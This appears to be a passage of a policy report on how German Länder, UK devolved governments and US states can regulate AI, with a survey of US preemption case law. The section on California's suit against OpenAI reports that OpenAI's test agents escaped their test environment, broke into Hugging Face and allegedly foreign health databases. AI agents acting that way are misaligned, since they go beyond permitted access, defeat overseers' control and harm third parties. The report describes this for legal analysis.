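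A Land has much less control over how a supplier builds the software. In its 2023 judgment, the court warned that learning systems can develop in ways that officials find hard to follow, causing the state to lose control over them. It also warned that software from private companies or other countries carries a risk of hidden manipulation or access. A Land can refuse to buy the software, insist on contract terms or build its own tool.

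A Land has no such choice over AI it does not buy. Its education ministry can keep a chatbot out of lessons, but pupils can open the same chatbot at home, and the Land employs the teachers and school psychologists who deal with the effects. Someone can also use an image generator to make fake nude pictures of a classmate. The federation writes the criminal law that covers this, the European Commission supervises the most powerful models, and the Land pays the detectives, prosecutors and judges.

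### Kalkar: signing a permit on someone else's orders

German Länder faced a starker version of this problem with nuclear power. The federation wrote the Atomic Energy Act, and the Länder licensed and inspected reactors on its behalf. Under this arrangement, called federal commissioned administration, Article 85 of the constitution lets federal ministers give the Länder binding instructions. A Land could therefore have to license a reactor that its own government thought unsafe.

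A consortium built a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the state wanted further study of the reactor's safety before it granted the remaining permits. In 1988 the federal environment minister instructed the state on how to proceed. North Rhine-Westphalia challenged the instruction in the Federal Constitutional Court and lost in May 1990.

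The Court separated two powers. The Land always keeps the power to deal with outside parties, so it signs the permit and answers the company's letters. It can decide what the permit says only until the federation claims that power by issuing an instruction. A Land therefore cannot complain in the Constitutional Court that an instruction is wrong in law or in science. Nor can it rely on its residents' right to life, because that right belongs to the residents, who may challenge the permit in court themselves.

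The judgment left a Land four grounds on which to contest an instruction:

1. The subject is not one that the Länder administer on the federation's behalf.
2. The instruction is unclear, so the Land cannot tell that it is binding or what it requires.
3. The federation gave the Land no chance to state its view, or ignored that view, although the matter was not urgent.
4. The federation has grossly neglected its duty of care and ordered something that nobody could possibly justify, given the general danger to life or other important interests.

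The fourth ground is for extreme cases, and a disagreement between experts would not meet it. The third is more useful because it requires the federation to listen and answer.

After losing in court, the Land was still handling the permit applications, and the permits were still missing when the federal research minister announced in March 1991 that the project was over. It had cost about 7 billion marks. The Land's opposition was one of several reasons, as costs had soared and electricity companies had lost interest in breeder reactors. Still, the Land had been able to delay the project because it processed the applications, even though it had no right to decide the outcome.

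A Land that follows an instruction should also get it in writing. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the federal environment ministry asked the Länder to shut their oldest reactors for three months. Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to stop its Biblis plant without first hearing the company, and the courts held the order unlawful. RWE sued Hesse and the federation for 235 million euros, and the two governments argued over which of them had really made the decision.

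Under the AI Act, the federation cannot give the Länder instructions like those it gave North Rhine-Westphalia over the Kalkar reactor in 1988, because the Länder supervise their own bodies as their own affair. They are therefore freer than North Rhine-Westphalia was, but only on the matters they control. They have less say over the design of a frontier model than North Rhine-Westphalia had over the reactor. It could demand a hearing and its signature was necessary, whereas a company can release a model in Europe without any Land's signature.

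### What a Land can still contest about AI

| What the Land objects to | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The AI Act or the new dates | Persuade the Bundesrat to sue in the EU's Court of Justice on the ground that the EU should have left the matter to lower tiers. The time limit is about two months from publication, and it has expired for both laws. |
| A federal statute that put a federal agency in charge of Land schools or police | Ask the Federal Constitutional Court to strike it down |
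| A Commission decision, or inaction, on a model | Send evidence, and lodge a formal complaint if the Land has built a system on that model |
| A company's AI medical device or machine | Investigate through its product-safety authority, and order changes or a withdrawal |
| A system that its own police or schools use | Refuse it, or regulate it by Land law within constitutional limits |

Under the third row, the Act gives "downstream providers", meaning those who build an AI system on someone else's model, a right to complain. The Länder may qualify as downstream providers because they have jointly commissioned a school chatbot, telli, that runs on commercial language models. A hospital or police force that only uses a chatbot has no such right, though the Commission may act on evidence it provides.

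In the fourth row, the Länder have more power than they seemed to want in the Bundesrat. If a diagnostic tool misreads scans, a Land inspector with authority over the manufacturer has legal power over the product, which a Canadian province mostly lacks. If the company withholds information about the underlying model, the authority can also ask the AI Office for it. The Act's rules on serious incident reports, covered later in this report, should help too. But a Land may have only a handful of people who can use these powers, which supports the Bundesrat's case for pooling.

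The Länder also face a financial risk. If Germany breaks EU law, for example because a Land never sets up a working supervisor, the Commission can take Germany to court and ask for financial penalties. Article 104a of the Basic Law makes the tier responsible for the failure pay them.

### Reserved matters in the United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the AI Act was adopted, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland depend on Westminster for the rules that the Länder get from the EU. Wales and Northern Ireland have statutes like the Scotland Act, each with its own list of subjects kept for the UK Parliament.

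| Subject | Scotland | Wales | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of products | Reserved | Reserved | Mostly reserved |
| Internet services | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved |
| Data protection | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved |
| Health services | Devolved | Devolved | Devolved |
| Schools | Devolved | Devolved | Devolved |
| Policing | Devolved | Reserved | Devolved since 2010 |

"Reserved" means something slightly different in Northern Ireland, where the Assembly may legislate on a reserved matter if the UK government's Northern Ireland secretary consents. Northern Ireland still follows EU rules on medical devices and many other goods, under the agreement that keeps its border with Ireland open.

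The devolved governments are in a weaker position than a Land. They have no second chamber where they can object, and no court can strike down a UK statute for interfering with their powers. By convention, Westminster does not normally legislate on devolved matters without their consent, but the Supreme Court held in 2017 that judges cannot enforce the convention.

When a devolved law comes close to a reserved matter, its validity depends on its purpose. In 2010 the Scottish Parliament banned tobacco displays in shops and cigarette sales from vending machines. Imperial Tobacco argued that both bans concerned consumer protection and product safety, which are reserved. The Supreme Court upheld the bans in 2012 because their purpose was to improve public health by making smoking less attractive. A Scottish ban on advertising AI companions near schools could be defended in the same way. A Scottish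 law requiring OpenAI to have ChatGPT respond to suicidal users in a particular way would be much harder to defend, since it would regulate internet services, which are also reserved.

Scotland's clearest powers are over its own services. In 2020 it created a biometrics commissioner, whose statutory code covers how the police collect and use fingerprints, DNA and facial images. Wales could not do the same for its police forces.

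### How the Internal Market Act can defeat a valid devolved law

Even a law within devolved powers may have little effect on trade. The United Kingdom Internal Market Act 2020, which Westminster passed although the Scottish and Welsh parliaments refused consent, replaced the EU's rules against trade barriers within the UK. Under its main principle for goods, mutual recognition, a product that can lawfully be sold in the part of the UK where it was made or imported can also be sold in the other parts without meeting their rules on matters such as contents, packaging or labelling. A stricter devolved rule remains law, but it binds only goods produced in the part of the UK that made the rule or imported directly into it. A second principle forbids rules that discriminate against goods from elsewhere in the UK.

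Scotland's deposit scheme for drinks containers conflicted with the first principle in 2023. Shoppers would have paid 20 pence on each can and each plastic or glass bottle, refunded when they returned the container. Waste policy is devolved, and the Scottish Parliament had approved the scheme in 2020. But a drinks company could have argued that lemonade bottled in Leeds and lawfully sold in England without a deposit could also be sold in Glasgow without one. A scheme that bound Scottish bottlers but exempted their English competitors would have been unworkable.

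The Act lets UK ministers exclude a subject from its principles, so Scotland asked for an exclusion. In May 2023 the UK government offered a temporary one, on condition that Scotland left out glass and matched the schemes planned elsewhere in the UK. Scottish ministers said the scheme could not go ahead on those terms, and in June they postponed it to October 2025 at the earliest. The company set up to run it collapsed within weeks, and Biffa, the waste firm hired to collect the containers, later sued the Scottish government for more than 160 million pounds. Scotland now plans to start with England and Northern Ireland in October 2027, without glass.

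The Act was only one cause. Scotland had already postponed the scheme several times because businesses were not ready, and many small producers opposed it. The UK government also reasonably argued that different labels and deposits would raise costs on both sides of the border. It had agreed to an exclusion for single-use plastics in 2022, so a refusal was not automatic. But ministers in London, whose voters mostly live in England, ended up making the decision about a devolved policy.

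The same could happen to AI inside a physical product. Suppose that Scotland, after several children came to harm, banned the sale of talking toys whose chatbots had not passed a mental-health test. The ban might fail at the first step because it is a rule on product safety. If it survived because its purpose was children's health, shops in Edinburgh could still sell untested toys that came in through England. Only toys made in Scotland or imported directly into it would need the test. Chatbots sold as online subscriptions are services, for which the Act has separate and somewhat weaker rules, but the reservation of internet services would probably stop a Scottish law on them before those rules mattered.

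For a devolved government, restricting a product's use is legally safer than restricting its sale. Scotland could forbid its schools to use the toys, wherever they came from, because mutual recognition protects the right to sell a product but doesn't require anyone to buy it. To ban their sale, it would have to ask the UK government for an exclusion. After a review of the Act in 2025, the UK government promised to make exclusions easier to get when they have little effect on trade. That might help with a niche toy, but is unlikely to help with a chatbot that millions of people use.

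## Using the powers the lower tier keeps

Most lower-tier governments, like Scotland in the case of talking toys, have wide power over their own purchases and staff, but less power the closer they come to regulating a product's design. Their tools, ordered from least to most open to legal challenge, are conditions on their own purchases, rules for the professions and services they govern, enforcement of generally applicable law, duties on deployers, and duties on developers.

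A hypothetical case shows how far each of these powers reaches. School nurses in a province or state discover that AI has told 40 pupils with asthma that they can stop using their inhalers if they do breathing exercises. Three of the pupils end up in hospital. Ten pupils got the advice from a tutoring program that the school board had bought, six from an app that calls itself a "virtual lung nurse", and 24 from a general-purpose chatbot on their own phones. All three products run on a model that a company trained in another jurisdiction.

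### Conditions on what the government buys and uses

A government can be selective about the software it buys. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the US Supreme Court let South Dakota reserve cement from its state-owned plant for its own residents during a shortage, because the dormant Commerce Clause does not restrict a state that is itself buying or selling. But federal law can still override a purchasing policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court struck down a Massachusetts policy that penalised bidders for state contracts if they did business in Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. A condition about the product itself, such as how a tutoring program answers children's health questions, is legally much safer than one meant to punish a supplier for unrelated conduct.

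Texas used its power over state-issued devices on 31 January 2025, when Governor Greg Abbott banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from them. New York followed in February. Both governors acted within weeks of the app becoming popular, and neither needed a new statute. The bans covered only government devices, so residents could still use DeepSeek on their personal devices.

In the asthma case, the school board can switch off the tutoring program the same day, which protects ten of the 40 pupils. After that, its options depend on the contract it signed. A good contract requires the supplier to hand over test results and chat logs, report similar failures at other schools, and repay the public cost of any harm. Those terms would do much to close two of the accountability gaps, lack of information and lack of repayment, without any new law.

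Few school boards get such terms, because a supplier with thousands of customers offers a standard contract and a small buyer signs it. Joint buying helps, as with the German Länder's school chatbot. Suppliers also add AI features to programs that schools already use, so nobody at the board decides to buy them. A promise to repay is useful only if the supplier can pay. Los Angeles's school district launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024 and switched it off about three months later, after the start-up that built it furloughed most of its staff.

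### Rules for professions and public services

States and provinces decide who may practise as a nurse or therapist. In August 2025, Illinois used this power to pass the first US state law on AI in professional mental health care, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Illinois Enacts First-in-the-Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone but a licensed professional from offering therapy to the public, including through an AI on the internet. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. The therapist may not let it conduct therapy with clients, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions, and must approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state's licensing department can impose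 a penalty of up to 10,000 dollars per violation after a hearing. Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026).

The act exempts self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy. A general-purpose chatbot that comforts a distressed teenager may fit that exemption, while an app built for counselling does not. Ash, an AI counselling app, is no longer available to users in Illinois. Its makers complained that the state had banned apps like theirs and left general chatbots free to cause harm, the Associated Press reported in September 2025. They had an interest in saying so, but the act's wording gives them some support. The department also has to learn of a violation before it can act, and people who like their chatbot seldom report it.

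Older licensing laws can also help. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, including psychiatrists, for practising medicine without a licence, according to *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (Ruttenberg, 2026). Many places restrict who may use the title of nurse, so the "virtual lung nurse" could face a similar charge, and a licensing board could help six more pupils. The board would have a much weaker case against a chatbot that never claimed to be a nurse.

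For the 24 pupils who used the general chatbot, the government can work through people it already governs, for example by telling school nurses to ask asthmatic pupils what advice they got from a chatbot. Ohio required every school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, and those policies would be a natural place for such an instruction. Governments can regulate police use of AI in the same way. California requires officers who use AI to draft a report to disclose it, and requires their departments to keep the first draft.

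Utah has used its power over the professions to let AI do more. Its AI office can suspend state rules for a company during a supervised trial, and in January 2026 it announced one in which an AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Another trial began in October, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review described the safeguards in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

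Utah chose the trial and can end it. If the AI makes a mistake, the state pays part of the resulting costs through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes that the states and the federal government fund together. This arrangement is closer to Olson's principle of fiscal equivalence than anything British Columbia had before Tumbler Ridge, although patients still bear most of the danger.

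### Enforcing law that applies to everyone

Consumer protection, negligence and nuisance law could cover all 40 pupils, whichever product they used, and a company cannot easily argue that these laws single out AI.

California's suit against OpenAI is a prominent test of such laws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it ran its tests. Public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community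 shares, and he alleges that the testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

Bonta wants court orders to end these practices and remove the nuisance. He also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that California appeared to have singled out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI's actions since July included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A state can choose which company to sue first, so the objection to being singled out is stronger politically than legally.

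The size of any penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation. Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be 400,000 dollars, a negligible amount for OpenAI. It could instead count each misleading statement, as a California appeal court did in 2022 when it upheld about 302 million dollars in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The orders about testing could still matter more than the penalty under either method.

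The investigation also produced information, though less than the state wanted. Bonta says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, which Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, described as an accusation of stonewalling. If the allegation is true, states with smaller legal staffs and no AI companies can expect to get even less.

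Other states are suing over what ChatGPT tells people, which is closer to the asthma case. On 14 October eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noticed in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share large identical passages. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice. Pusateri pointed to the company's parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

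Florida sued first, on 1 June, and its case shows how slow this route can be. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state relied on consumer law, negligence and nuisance, among other grounds, and asked for up to 10,000 dollars per violation. A month later OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that one count depended on a federal rule about children's data. Florida called the move "preposterous" and asked the judge to send the case back. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that she had not ruled by 21 August, seven weeks after the move. An attorney general who wants to stay in state court has good reason to leave federal rules out of the complaint.

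States that persist can win large sums. New Mexico kept its case against Meta in state court and won $942 million through a jury penalty and a nuisance order. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports, as background to the October suits, that Meta has also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

A lawyer in the asthma case would look first for a false promise, such as a claim that the chatbot was safe for children or reliable on health. If the company had plainly warned users not to rely on it for medical advice, the consumer claim would be weaker. The state might then have to argue negligence and prove that the advice put the three pupils in hospital. A Canadian province could use its own consumer statute, and in British Columbia private citizens can also ask a court to stop a deceptive practice. German Länder have no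 equivalent of an American attorney general who sues on behalf of consumers, so consumer associations bring most such cases there.

### Duties on deployers

Deployers include hospitals, employers and companies that run chatbot services. A duty on deployers singles out AI, so it is easier to challenge than a general law. But it regulates what happens inside the territory, so a Commerce Clause challenge to it is weak.

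California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations.

- The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think it human.
- It must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who raise these subjects to a crisis service.
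- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break.
- From July 2027 it must report each year to the state's suicide-prevention office how often it made crisis referrals.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on an app company's website, counted twelve companion-chatbot laws in eleven states by late October.

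SB 243 would not have helped the asthmatic pupils. Advice to stop using an inhaler is not content about suicide or self-harm in the ordinary sense, so an operator could follow its protocol fully while its chatbot went on giving the advice. The extra duties apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, which also gives operators a reason not to find out. Colorado's new law would not have helped the pupils either, since it covers decisions about people, such as who gets a loan.

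A legislature could close this gap by requiring chatbots to refer children to a nurse or pharmacist whenever they ask about stopping a medicine. Because that rule would control what the chatbot may answer, it would invite a stronger free-speech challenge than a disclosure rule.

Deployers also depend on what developers tell them. A school board can warn parents about a known weakness in its tutoring program, but it cannot easily test for weaknesses that the developer has found but not disclosed.

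### Duties on developers

In the asthma case a single model produced all the bad advice, so a duty on its developer would deal with the problem at the source. But that duty would also be the easiest rule to challenge. If a state told developers how a model must answer children's health questions, a company could raise Commerce Clause and free-speech objections. A province would have to show how its rule differs from the Châteauguay council's attempt to move a phone mast. A German Land could not pass such a rule, because EU law already governs the subject.

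The American frontier laws avoid part of this trouble by requiring plans, reports and audits without regulating the model's answers. A model that gives bad asthma advice could pass every audit Illinois requires, so PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) overstates what the audits check when it describes the state's law as making companies prove that their systems are safe before release.

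Some states are asking judges to impose duties on AI developers. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the October suits ask for restrictions on developing self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be shown. A county judge in Iowa would probably hesitate to supervise research in California. A settlement is more plausible, because a company can agree to changes that no state could impose by statute. The company may also find it cheaper to make those changes everywhere, which would help pupils in states that never sued, though only years after the nurses raised the alarm.

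### Where the tools run out

If British Columbia fined OpenAI and the company refused to pay, the province would have to ask a court in California to enforce the fine. California's statute on foreign judgments covers money that one party owes another but excludes fines and penalties. A judgment for compensation would be easier to enforce. Enforcement is also easier between American states, because the Constitution generally requires them to honour one another's judgments.

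People can use a downloadable model without going through the company that made it. Texas could ban DeepSeek's app from its phones, but DeepSeek had already published the model itself, and anyone with a suitable computer could run a copy. If a business hosts the copy, that business is the deployer and the state can regulate it. If a pupil runs it on a laptop, no company receives the messages or keeps logs, and nobody can correct the model after the nurses report it.

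Even when the lower tier has power over a company, someone has to find the fault, and few school boards or health ministries employ people to look for it. Suppose the chatbot gives the dangerous advice in one out of 200 conversations. A tester who asks about inhalers 100 times has a 61 percent chance of never seeing it (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once takes about 600 conversations, and the tester has to start again when the company updates the model. A province could do this for one question about one illness, but not for everything a child might ask.

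Some harm also occurs before any deployer is involved. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, when no customer was using the models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. Even perfect purchasing rules, licensing laws and deployer duties would not have applied in that case, because nobody in the foreign government's territory had bought or used the system. A health ministry in that position could sue in its own courts and try to enforce the judgment in California, or wait to see what California's attorney general obtains.

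## Checking what state law survives national safety rules: nuclear power, medicines, cars and pesticides

The parents of the 40 asthmatic pupils can sue the developer for negligence, which their state's officials mostly cannot do. If juries keep finding against the developer, it may change a model that no state legislature could redesign. The state gains too, because victims who win damages need less public help, and Medicaid can usually reclaim part of what it spent on them. Congress could pass a national safety law that ends such suits or one that allows them. The US Supreme Court has had to decide which Congress did for nuclear plants, medicines, cars and pesticides, and it has often treated a state's own safety rules differently from its residents' lawsuits.

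### Nuclear power: no state safety rules, but damages

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the most dangerous waste. Utilities sued, arguing that Congress had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sole control over nuclear safety. In *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), all nine justices upheld the California law. Seven of them agreed with the utilities that states could not regulate nuclear safety, but accepted California's explanation that its concern was cost, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close and leave customers with the bill. Congress had left states their traditional power to decide how much electricity they need, what kind of plant should supply it and what customers pay. An NRC licence also permits a utility to build a plant but does not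 require it to, so utilities could obey the California law without breaking any federal rule.

The law professor Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, welcomed the result but called the line between economic and safety rules a fiction. California's legislators had acted just before a vote on a harsher ballot measure, prompted by public fear of nuclear power. Another state could pass the same ban, explain it carelessly and lose in court. The Court gave states more room in 2019, in a case about a company that wanted to mine uranium in Virginia despite the state's ban. According to Justia's summary of *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the Court held that the NRC's powers begin only after the ore leaves the ground. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch added that, on the company's reading, neither the state nor the federal government could have regulated the special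 risks of uranium mining.

A similar distinction could matter for AI. If Congress gave a federal agency sole control over the safety of models, a state could probably still refuse to approve a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills. The state would probably lose in court if it cited the danger of the models inside.

Lawsuits survived national rules better than state safety rules did. Karen Silkwood worked in a laboratory at an Oklahoma plant where Kerr-McGee made plutonium fuel. Over three days in November 1974, monitors found plutonium on her body and then in her apartment. She died in a car crash the following week, and her father sued. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984), the jury awarded 500,000 dollars for her injuries, 5,000 dollars for her belongings and 10 million dollars in punitive damages, which punish a defendant. An appeals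 court cancelled the injury award because it thought the state's workers' compensation scheme covered her injuries. It also cancelled the punitive damages because it thought a state could not punish conduct that only the NRC may regulate.

The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that federal law did not bar the punitive damages. Congress had kept safety rules from the states because it doubted their expertise, but it had created no federal remedy for people injured by radiation, and the majority did not believe that Congress had silently left them with nothing. In 1957 Congress had set up an insurance scheme for nuclear accidents, with up to 60 million dollars of private cover and 500 million from the government, on the assumption that victims would sue under state law. Kerr-McGee argued that a large award works like a safety rule. The majority agreed but held that Congress was willing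 "to tolerate whatever tension there was".

Kerr-McGee had also mostly obeyed federal rules. The NRC found one violation, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples, although a federal official testified that the plant had not kept radiation as low as it reasonably could. Justice Harry Blackmun objected in dissent that a jury could now penalise a company for ignoring safety procedures that the state's experts had no power to require. Kerr-McGee settled in 1986 for $1.38 million without admitting liability.

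### Medicines and devices: who could change the label

Most suits over medicines and devices depend on whether the company gave adequate warnings. Congress wrote a preemption clause for medical devices in 1976 but none for prescription drugs.

A Medtronic balloon catheter burst while Charles Riegel's doctor was using it to widen a blocked artery. The doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure, and its label warned against using it in arteries like Riegel's. Riegel sued Medtronic over the catheter's design and label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed both in detail and forbidden changes without its approval, and federal law bars states from imposing any requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that an award of damages is such a requirement, so the suit failed. Riegel could still have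 won by proving that Medtronic had broken the FDA's rules.

Few devices go through that review. In 2005 the FDA approved 32 devices this way and cleared 3,148 by a quicker route, in which the maker mainly has to show that its device resembles one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker cleared by the quicker route. Most AI diagnostic tools in the United States have also been cleared by that route, so patients they harm can usually still sue.

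Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost part of her right arm to gangrene after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method and some of it reached an artery. The label warned of the danger but did not rule out the method. A jury found the warning inadequate, and the manufacturer, Wyeth, owed her more than $6 million. Wyeth argued that it had used the label the FDA approved. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for Levine by six votes to three, because an FDA regulation let a manufacturer strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards. The FDA's approval would have protected Wyeth from liability only if there had been clear evidence that the agency would have rejected a stronger warning.

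The FDA declared in 2006 that its approval of a label displaces state claims like Levine's. The Court gave the declaration no weight because the agency had reversed its long-held view without letting the public comment. The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, invited comments on its proposal about AI and state law.

Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court ruled against patients with a similar complaint. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken a generic stomach drug for years and developed a severe movement disorder. Federal law required a generic's label to match that of the brand-name drug, so its makers could not add a warning on their own. They could have asked the FDA for help, but the Court held, five to four, that a claim fails when a company cannot comply with state law without the federal government's permission and assistance. The majority conceded that the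 women could have sued if their pharmacists had dispensed the brand-name version. In 2013 the Court also rejected the argument that a generic manufacturer could comply with both state and federal law by taking its drug off the market.

### Cars: when the regulator wanted variety

Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C. and sued Honda because the car had no airbag. Honda could have installed one without asking permission, and under the federal car-safety statute, obeying a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability at common law (law that judges develop through cases, including negligence). The Supreme Court still ruled against Geier, five to four, in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000).

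The majority accepted that the savings clause kept suits outside the statute's express preemption clause, but held that judges could still ask whether a particular suit would obstruct a federal purpose. The Department of Transportation had required automatic protection in only some 1987 cars and wanted manufacturers to try different kinds, partly because it feared that drivers would resent airbags. A rule requiring an airbag in every car would have defeated that plan.

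Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision in 2002 while wearing only a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a Mazda minivan. Passengers with shoulder belts survived. Federal rules let manufacturers install either kind of belt in that seat. Mazda relied on *Geier*, but in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the family. Regulators had declined to require shoulder belts there mainly because they thought the cost too high for the benefit, not because they wanted to preserve a mix of belts. Under *Williamson*, the reason for a federal choice matters as much as the choice itself, so a regulator that leaves AI companies an option can affect future suits by how it explains that decision.

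### Pesticides: the label that Monsanto had to use

Under the federal pesticide statute, states may not impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas peanut farmers claimed that a weedkiller had stunted their crops in certain soils and that Dow had not warned them. The Supreme Court allowed state-law claims that required no more than the federal statute did, and sent the case back for lower courts to compare the Texas and federal requirements.

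John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The jury rejected his claims of negligence and defective design, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which left only the claim about the label. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him on that claim by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* on 25 June 2026.

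Justice Brett Kavanaugh's reasoning for the majority has four steps.

1. A jury's verdict that a label needed a warning is a state labelling requirement.
2. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly judged the active ingredient, glyphosate, unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a warning.
3. EPA regulations required Monsanto to use the approved label until the agency agreed to a change.
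4. Missouri's requirement was therefore additional to the federal one, and the statute displaced it.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Gorsuch, answered that the federal statute itself forbids selling a pesticide without the necessary warnings, which is all that Missouri's law required. Congress had also written that registration is no defence to an offence under the statute. She cited the EPA's approval in 1999 of a Roundup label with no warning that the product could leak, and its decision in 2000 to penalise Monsanto for selling the product with that label. Jackson also counted at least six occasions on which the EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings without prior approval.

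The two sides disagreed about *Bates* as well. Kavanaugh stressed that the EPA had reviewed whether Roundup was safe but not how well the farmers' weedkiller worked. Jackson replied that if an approved label settled everything, the Court would have had no reason to send the farmers' case back. I think most readers of the two opinions would agree that her reading fits the text of *Bates* better, but a state's lawyers have to plan around the majority, which included justices appointed by presidents of both parties and called *Riegel* decisive. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to cover similar clauses for over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods.

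Missouri could still ban Roundup, because the federal pesticide statute lets states regulate the sale and use of pesticides, and Kavanaugh mentioned a ban as an example. So a state that thinks a weedkiller needs a cancer warning may ban the product but may not require the warning. Farmers who rely on the product would oppose a ban much more strongly than a warning label, so legislatures will seldom want to use this power.

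### The working rule

| Case | What federal law had settled | Could the company have done more on its own? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Silkwood* (1984) | General radiation rules | Yes | Suit survived |
| *Geier* (2000) | A deliberate mix of safety devices | Yes | Suit failed |
| *Bates* (2005) | Nothing specific about crop damage | The Court did not rest on this | Suit could survive if it matched federal law |
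| *Riegel* (2008) | This device's design and label | No | Suit failed |
| *Wyeth* (2009) | A label the company could strengthen | Yes | Suit survived |
| *Mensing* (2011) | A label identical to the brand's | No | Suit failed |
| *Williamson* (2011) | Two permitted kinds of belt | Yes | Suit survived |
| *Durnell* (2026) | This label, without a cancer warning | No, according to the majority | Suit failed |

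State-law suits tend to survive when national law sets a minimum and the company could lawfully have done more without asking permission. They tend to fail when federal officials set the exact design or label that the plaintiff complains about. *Geier* is an exception, because Honda won even though it was free to do more. That exception has stayed narrow since *Williamson*, and it requires evidence that the regulator wanted different companies to make different choices.

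Canadian judges reason similarly. In *Ryan v. Victoria* (1999), a motorcyclist fell when his tyre caught in the gap beside a railway track. Federal rules allowed a gap that wide, but the Supreme Court of Canada still held the railways liable. It said that obeying a regulation is a stronger defence when the regulation specifies exactly what to do, and the railways had been free to leave a narrower gap.

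### What injured people had left

Durnell could ask the EPA to change the label or cancel the registration, and go to court if it refused. Kavanaugh offered this as an answer to the worry that evidence might emerge after approval. A new label or a cancellation might protect future gardeners, but the EPA would not pay Durnell's medical bills. Mensing was unlikely to win compensation from the brand-name manufacturer either, because it had not made the pills she took and most courts reject such claims. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic manufacturers strengthen their own warnings, which would have reopened suits like hers against them, but it dropped the idea in 2018.

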